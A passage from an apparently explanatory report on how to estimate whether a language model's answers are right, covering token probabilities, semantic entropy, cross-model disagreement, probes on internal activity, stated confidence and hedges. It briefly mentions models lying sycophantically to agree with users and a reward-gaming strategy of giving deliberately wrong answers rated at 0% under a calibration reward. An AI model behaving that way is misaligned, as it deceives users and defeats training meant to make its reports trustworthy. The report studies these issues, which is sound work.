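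| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities computed while the model wrote the answer | Almost none | Not from the chat window; developers can read them for open models and some commercial ones |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Ask the same question several times and compare meanings | Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one | Yes, by hand |
| Agreement among different models | Ask several models and compare meanings | At least one answer per model | Yes, by hand |
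| Internal classifier | Train a small program to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity | High to train, low to run | No |

### Token probabilities

The average probability of the tokens in an answer is the easiest score to obtain, because the software has already computed it. It is often informative on factual questions. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) explains that a model tends to give high probabilities to the tokens of an answer it has learned, and lower, more variable ones to the tokens of a guess. The score also remained informative on new sets of questions. A program that judged difficulty from the question alone failed on trivia, because it had learned which questions were easy on one test.

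A low probability can also reflect wording, because different ways of writing the same date share its probability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that token probabilities therefore mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

This problem also affects multiple-choice questions, even though the answer is a single letter, because a model may start its reply with a word such as "The" or "Let". If "B" has a probability of 0.06, the other letters share 0.02 and ordinary words take the rest, the model's confidence in B is 6% when the evaluator counts everything and 75% when the evaluator counts only the valid letters. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) calculated the expected calibration error both ways for five small models on five tests.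 The two results differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.89 counting everything and 0.07 counting only the valid letters, so a published calibration figure means little without its definition.

Pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the training that turns them into assistants makes their probabilities less reliable, even when it improves their accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for this loss of calibration.

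The effect can be large when models answer in their own words. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put about 22,000 trivia questions to five open models, before and after later training. They counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Later training multiplied the number of these confident errors by 10 to 35.

That comparison somewhat overstates the change, because later training also raised the probabilities of right answers. A fairer measure is the share of answers at the 95% level that were wrong, which can be calculated from the published counts. Before the later training, this share was 3% to 4%, roughly the error rate expected at 95% confidence. Afterwards it was between 11% and 26%. For one model, Qwen3-8B, 50 of 1,935 such answers were wrong before the later training and 1,768 of 6,908 were wrong after it.

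Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models, but the chat format also contributes. When they gave three tuned models plain text to complete instead of a chat message, the number of confident errors fell by 47% to 83% but was still 4 to 14 times as high as in the pretrained versions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so they could not separate the two causes.

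### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested uses this tendency by comparing just two answers and abstaining if they differ. Semantic entropy, the best-known measure of this kind, uses more answers and gives a graded score. This report describes the version that Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Nature*.

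The software first samples about ten answers to the same question, at a temperature high enough for them to vary. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group when the question asks for the capital of France. A second language model can make these judgments. Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of the answers in each group and ln is the natural logarithm:

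semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose that ten answers to a question about when a company was founded split into seven for 1998, two for 1997 and one for 2001. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The score is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A score of 0.80 nats represents as much uncertainty as a choice among about 2.2 equally likely answers. The score ranges from zero, when all ten answers agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers would also score 2.30, even if seven of them gave the same year.

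This version uses only the number of answers in each group, so it works without access to token probabilities. The full version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, and the two perform about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping. They designed it to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which are close to guesses in the sense used here. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

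Grouping errors can cause the software to flag a correct answer as doubtful. This happened when a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, and the software put the two dates in separate groups. Long texts are even harder to group because repeated versions may cover different facts. For biographies, the researchers used software to extract each claim, write questions that the claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. A page with dozens of claims could therefore require hundreds of extra answers.

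For current assistants, the share of matching answers is better treated as a way to rank answers than as a probability of being right. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), pretrained models' rates of agreement match their accuracy well, so seven matching answers out of ten can fairly be read as a 70% chance of being right. Tuning by reinforcement learning breaks this match, as does having the model reason step by step before it answers, and both are common in current assistants.

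### When all the answers are the same and wrong

Semantic entropy measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true, so ten identical answers have zero entropy even if they all repeat a misconception.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors of this kind, calling an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. The low scores follow almost automatically from how the researchers selected the errors. More importantly, they found that self-consistent errors did not become rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whereas errors that varied did. If that pattern continues, repeating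 a question will catch a shrinking share of the mistakes that remain.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement among repeated answers predicts correctness on hard questions. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course ran models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on mathematics problems and on GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, sampling 50 answers each time. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so selecting for high agreement hardly helped. It helped more when the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step. That model's majority answers were wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% when agreement was high.

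These figures come from models released in 2025, and Ding did not test models trained to reason. Some of the test's official answers may also be wrong, which would inflate the error rates. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than from the science. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in only 56% of them.

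Much of the agreement among wrong answers arises because the model favours one particular wrong answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to simulate independent draws, weighted by how often the model had chosen each wrong answer to the same question in other runs. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong answers to the science questions, 59% to 78% on the mathematics problems, and nearly all of the agreement for five open models. Fifty samples measure the model's preference more precisely than five do, but they add no new evidence about whether the answer is true.

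Confident errors are also often consistent. For 68% of the confident errors made by the tuned models that Huang and colleagues studied, the model kept giving the same invented answer when the researchers sampled ten more. They also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for pretrained models but only 0.51 for tuned ones. That drop can't apply to tuned models in general, because semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the models in the main comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, all of which were tuned. The lower figure may reflect the focus on confident errors.

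### Disagreement among different models

A second model may not tend toward the same wrong answer as the first. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) bases an uncertainty score on this idea. MIT News covered the work in March 2026 in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*.

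Their software rates how similar two answers are in meaning. Suppose one model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another, but only 0.40 to answers from other models. The model's disagreement with itself is 1 − 0.95, or 0.05. Its additional disagreement with the other models is 0.95 − 0.40, or 0.55. The total uncertainty is the sum, 0.60. Judged only by its own repeated answers, the model would have seemed almost certain. The researchers call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but *Position* (2025) shows that these terms have conflicting definitions elsewhere.

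The researchers tested the method on five small open models from different developers and ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarising. They compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one model, so both methods used the same number of samples. Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC on every task. The largest gain, 0.15, was on multi-fact questions, which require combining several facts. The effect on accuracy was smaller: when a system kept only the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on multi-fact questions and from 69.0% to 70.2% on trivia.

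The team also tried two commercial models on SimpleQA. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is not far above chance, so these results are better evidence for the principle than for relying on the score. The method also does poorly when a task has many good answers. For example, two accurate summaries of an article can differ a great deal, and the software counts that difference as uncertainty.

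Comparing models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Ding found a similar pattern in a small check on GPQA, where GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong.

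Overlapping training data is a likely cause, though none of these studies isolated it. If many websites repeat a false claim, models from several companies can learn it and give the same wrong answer. Models may also favour the same option positions, or agree on the right answer to a question whose answer key is wrong.

Tan and colleagues found a more encouraging result. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. At least part of the gap comes from differences in method. Tan and colleagues required the second model to repeat the same error in every sample, and their questions were not multiple-choice. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two models can easily choose the same one.

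Shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. If they also pick wrong options at random, they agree on a wrong answer on 3% of questions, so an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being right. That chance drops to 90% if they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the rate found by Kim and colleagues. Models also tend to fail on the same hard questions. If that raises the share both get wrong from 9% to 20%, the chance falls to 83%. Agreement is still useful evidence, but in this example agreed answers are wrong almost three times as often as independence would suggest.

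### Classifiers trained on internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A classifier, or "probe", learns to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It learns the weights from examples already marked right or wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested such classifiers on one small model, Gemma 3 4B. The best had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.70 for a score based on token probabilities. The model's stated confidence was barely better than chance.

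Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, extended the idea to long answers. They had open models write detailed texts about people, court cases, science and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model with web search, then checked the names, dates and citations and marked each as supported or not. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels to score every token, so that software can highlight a doubtful name while the model is still writing. They also trained a stronger version of the classifier that makes small adjustments to the model itself. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The training did not include the medical and mathematical questions.

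| Test | Token probabilities | Semantic entropy | Simple classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The classifiers' advantage was largest on long answers, where the other two scores were much less accurate. But even with an AUROC of 0.90, the stronger classifier caught about 70% of the unsupported details at a setting that falsely flagged 10% of the supported ones. In a text with 80 supported and 20 unsupported details, it would catch 14 of the unsupported ones, miss 6 and wrongly flag 8 supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they used the scores to stop a model from answering some SimpleQA questions, meaningfully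 reducing hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.

The labels were imperfect too. In a check on texts with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details. The approach also misses many errors in how things are related. For example, if a text names the wrong judge for a real case, the approach can miss the error because the judge and the case both exist.

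Classifiers learn from particular examples, so their value depends on how well they transfer to new subjects. The results in medicine and mathematics are encouraging. In *DRIFT* (2026), classifiers trained on one set of questions and tested on others mostly had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88. But Farquhar and colleagues found that an earlier classifier got worse on unfamiliar kinds of question and scored below semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues found that training only on short answers lowered AUROC on long ones by about 0.10.

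A classifier trained to detect some kinds of falsehood may fail completely on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 when classifiers were tested on the kind of statement they were trained on, and good transfer among several kinds of factual claim. But these classifiers failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to agree with the user. Training on examples of every kind solved the problem in that study, though a developer can do this only for known kinds of falsehood.

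Classifiers can also detect some of the errors that a model repeats every time. On the self-consistent errors collected by Tan and colleagues, classifiers trained on similar questions had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, while semantic entropy was near chance. The researchers then had a second model read the same answers and added a classifier trained on its internal activity. Combining the classifiers' scores raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93, so a second model can contribute evidence without writing its own answer.

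Ordinary users can't run any of these classifiers on a commercial chatbot because they don't have access to the model's internal activity. The company that runs the chatbot can build one into its product, and outsiders could pass the chatbot's text through an open model with a classifier attached. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, classifiers typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when they read text written by a different model.

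### Checks a user can do by hand

A chatbot user can repeat a question and ask other models, since both methods need only text. Repeating the question works best in a new conversation, because the old one still contains the first answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The response to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" is therefore not independent of the first answer.

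To check a long answer, a user can turn one important claim into a question, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies. If a text says that a company was founded in 1998, the user can ask "When was the company founded?" several times, without mentioning the year, and see whether the replies give the same year, even if the wording differs.

Rephrasing a question can expose doubt that an exact repeat would miss. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rephrasing than the pretrained version. If the question lists options, the user can also reorder them. The new wording should not hint at the expected answer or change the facts of the question, because the answer might then change for a good reason.

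A model from another company is a better choice for a second opinion than a different version of the same chatbot. Hamidieh told MIT News that using models from different companies worked best of the approaches the team tried, including more complex ones. If both chatbots search the web and cite the same page, they may be repeating the same mistake.

Asking a model the same question a few times can show that its answer is unstable, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 70% of the time, three replies will all give that answer about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Conflicting replies are more informative because, if the question has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and the user knows which detail to look up. If the replies all agree, the answer could still be an error that the model makes every time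 or that several models share, and only evidence from outside the models can rule that out.

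## Confidence that a model states in numbers or words

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a chatbot is to ask for one. A statement such as "I am 90% sure" adds one sentence to a reply, whereas checking whether a model's answers agree requires generating several more. Many replies also contain unrequested hedges such as "probably". With the best current models, these statements help show which answers are more likely to be right, but the percentages are often too high, especially on hard questions.

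### How the idea developed

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that a language model can evaluate its own answers. They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and read the probability it assigned to the word "true", a measure called P(True). In the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to state its confidence and found that its stated confidence matched its accuracy well. Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that, for models tuned as assistants, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. This made asking a model for its confidence attractive, since the method also works on commercial models that hide their probabilities.

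The 2023 result has not held in every later test. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked six tuned open models to rate every option in multiple-choice questions. Stated percentages had a higher calibration error than P(True) in all six.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

For Confidence Bench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that models could not learn the answers in training. The questions were split equally among spatial puzzles, calculations, particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. Each of 15 models chose an option and gave its chance of being right as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random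 guess. The table shows averages over three runs. Lower Brier scores and calibration errors (ECE) are better.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer (one run) | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
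| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
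| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how useful their confidence ratings are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got about 69% right, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213. Five models scored worse than the blind guesser's 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, although it was among Google's newest models at the time. It rated nearly every answer either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

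The two leading models roughly matched the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Their lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model, and one volunteer's result is weak evidence about people in general.

Results on ordinary trivia can be better still. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 such questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. The confidence each model stated with its answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for agreement with three repeated answers. But the models made only eight and nine errors respectively, so these figures are imprecise. The researchers also had to correct the answer key, which had marked several right answers wrong. Such mistakes matter a great deal here because a confident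 right answer marked wrong counts as a confident error.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 financial questions, three times each, about a set of invented memos, minutes and reports. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or above for all 123 of its answers. Its average rating was 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 rated 97 answers at 90 or above, with an average of 94.5, and 95% of them were right. Of the 20 answers it rated between 80 and 89, only 65% were right.

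The automatic grader exaggerated the models' overconfidence because it rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In a harder version of the test, with irrelevant documents mixed in, the six models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence rating of 80 or above. Provisional rescoring cut that share to about 50%. Sánchez does not rank the models because most of the differences between them could be due to chance. He works for the company Toryx.

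### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan before testing 11 models on six sets of questions. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

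Those subjects differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers created LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It predicts the age at death and states the chance that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the actual chance. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average when the actual chance was 10%. For 20 years, they stated 81% when it was 92%.

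Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people, and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Claude Haiku 3 is an extreme case. Its ratings averaged 80%, against an actual average of 53%. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one percentage point for each point that the best achievable chance of success fell, which means its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The reasoning models did much better. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results are mostly of historical interest.

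Overconfidence can still be large in a much stronger model if the task is hard enough. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). An audit found that 87 of these were clearly stated and still open. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87, but it settled nine.

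| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that would result from forecasting 50% for every problem. But the forecasts ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or above, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would settle.

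How the problems were selected contributed to the overconfidence. A problem could be selected because it was tractable or because the model had overestimated the chance of success, so a list chosen this way will contain many overestimates. The model also made its forecasts before any attempt at the problems, whereas a chatbot user usually wants a rating of a finished answer.

### Why the stated number can differ from internal signals

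A model generates a confidence figure such as "90%" as text, and the text it learned from is full of round numbers. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence figures from the chat models in LifeEval were multiples of five, as were 61% of those from the reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined were multiples of five. They also suggest that training on human ratings may raise stated confidence, if raters prefer answers that sound confident.

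A model's internal activity can contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They had each model answer every question 50 times to find how often it was right. They then trained a linear classifier to predict this success rate from the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. For Qwen, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rates. A similar classifier predicted the confidence the model would state.

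The weights of each classifier define a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen, the similarity between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this result suggests that the two signals are largely unrelated, not that they conflict. Groups of ten directions were also about as far apart as random groups, with average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, against 79 for the random groups.

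Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes. They used 11 prompts to get high and low confidence ratings for the same questions, and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting this difference while it wrote a rating. Mistral's average rating on the same mathematics problems was 65% without steering, 99% when they added the difference and 23% when they subtracted it, although its ability to solve the problems did not change.

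Steering can also improve calibration. The researchers used the accuracy classifier to set a target for each question and steered the stated number towards it, which reduced calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11. Steering only makes the model state the classifier's estimate, so the gain comes from the classifier, which learned from answers already marked right or wrong.

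Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed for calibrated statements, but that their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. This disconnect is probably less complete in larger models, since the ratings that Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash gave in the trivia test distinguished right answers from wrong ones well.

### Higher ratings for a model's own answers

Each message in a chat model's input is labelled as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested whether this label affects the model's confidence. Using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, they placed each of the four options in turn in either the user's message or the assistant's, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

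The six open models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. When they gave ratings as percentages, they rated an answer 18 points higher on average if it appeared as their own. The average gap was 27 points when they chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The gap in percentage ratings ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was 11 points for percentages and 22 for the verbal scale. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, raising the ratings of the user's answers.

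Only one of the four options can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting them as the user's reduced this overconfidence, but the average total was still between 135% and 243%.

Calibration improved too, but the design of the main test favoured that result. Three of every four answers the models rated were wrong, so almost any change that lowered the ratings would have improved calibration. In everyday use, where most answers may be right, the same reduction could make a model underconfident. Calibration also improved on average, though by less, for arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options.

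### Whether to ask for a rating in a separate conversation

These results suggest pasting the question and answer into a new conversation, labelling the answer "proposed answer", and asking how likely it is to be correct. This removes the label that inflates the ratings, but the evidence that the new rating will be more accurate is weaker.

Meyer and colleagues tried something similar by sending each finished answer back to the same model in a second call. For Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.96, but the Brier score worsened from 0.049 to 0.061. DeepSeek Flash did worse on both measures. Its Brier score worsened from 0.042 to 0.132, and its second ratings averaged 78% although 91% of its answers were right. With so few errors, the changes in AUROC could be due to chance, but DeepSeek's underconfidence is less likely to be, because it is an average over all 99 answers.

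Miao and Ungar also favour asking for a confidence rating separately from a solution. When they asked the model only for a rating, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned at best, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions partly opposed each other. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they asked for the rating first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave the number. In the separate condition, the model rated a problem without solving it, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

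A second rating is easy to get, and a low one is a good reason to check the answer, but a high one adds little because the same model may repeat its mistake. Ratings of different answers are hard to compare unless the request is worded the same way each time. When Meyer and colleagues rephrased the request without changing its meaning, ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and the ratings of between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold.

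### Hedges in ordinary prose

Researchers usually judge whether hedges are faithful to a model's internal uncertainty by checking how consistently the model repeats a claim. One common measure rates how decisively a claim is worded and how consistently the model repeats it, both from 0 to 1, and subtracts the gap between the two ratings from 1. It then averages the results, giving equal weight to each level of consistency. Perfectly faithful wording would score 1. A model that never hedged would score about 0.5, because its wording would suit the claims it always repeats but become less accurate as consistency fell. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so current hedging is only a modest improvement on none.

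That measure assumes that a model's "perhaps" expresses the same level of confidence that a reader takes it to express. A model could use hedges in its own way and still be informative, like a colleague who says "perhaps" when almost certain. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated how consistently, on average, the model repeated the claims it had qualified with that hedge.

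On new questions from the same set, these averages differed from the consistency of individual claims by 0.08 to 0.16. On questions from other sets, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29, so a phrase's meaning varied between tasks. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so they barely distinguished "possibly" from "likely".

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for one small model. For most models, then, a reader can learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains.

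Neither words nor numbers are consistently more reliable. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model given scenarios in which it should have been uncertain wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. But in the experiments on answer ownership, the verbal scale inflated stated confidence the most.

Developers can train a model to hedge more faithfully. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), samples several answers to each question and measures how often they agree. It converts that rate into a phrase, such as "unlikely" for 20% to 30%, adds the phrase to the answer and trains the model on the result. The training is meant to change how the model expresses its claims while leaving their content the same. Because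 the phrases are based on agreement between answers, the model will still sound certain about a misconception that it always repeats.

Another approach ties hedges to accuracy. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident a response sounds and correct that estimate using answers already marked right or wrong. Their software then finds hedges that convey the corrected level, and a language model rewrites the response with them. In tests on five open models, calibration error fell by up to 58% on the kinds of question used for the correction. Because readers interpret the same hedge differently, the method represents each phrase as a range of probabilities. But language models supplied the interpretations, so the gains may not carry over fully to human readers.

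### One rating for many claims

A single confidence rating for a long answer is hard to interpret. If a memo contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36% (0.95^20). A rating of 95% could therefore be accurate for a typical claim but far too high for the memo as a whole. The rating also doesn't show which claim to check.

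Asking for a rating of each claim avoids that ambiguity. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and rate every claim. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the claims against Wikipedia and marked 20 false. The researchers reviewed those 20 and overturned 15, which shows that even short biographies are hard to grade. Of the 100 claims, 83 had support, five were false, and Wikipedia did not settle the other 12.

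The supported claims had an average rating of 92% and the false ones 83%. The ratings separated true claims from false ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but five false claims are too few for a precise estimate. One false claim was rated at least 90%. A user would probably find errors sooner by checking the lowest-rated claims first than by checking at random, but could miss many of the false claims by checking only those rated below 80%.

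### Training with a proper scoring rule

Ordinary training by reinforcement learning rewards right answers and ignores stated confidence. A method called RLCR adds a penalty based on the Brier score. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give its reward as

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward is q minus the expected Brier penalty, which simplifies to

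q² − (c − q)²

The last term is zero only when c equals q, so the average reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating 95% earns 0.24. The maximum average reward, q², also rises with accuracy. Without the term for correctness, a model could avoid any penalty by giving deliberately wrong answers and rating them at 0%, a strategy that earns zero reward under the full formula.

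Wang and colleagues compared training methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. They trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on eight sets of such problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Further training | Right, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
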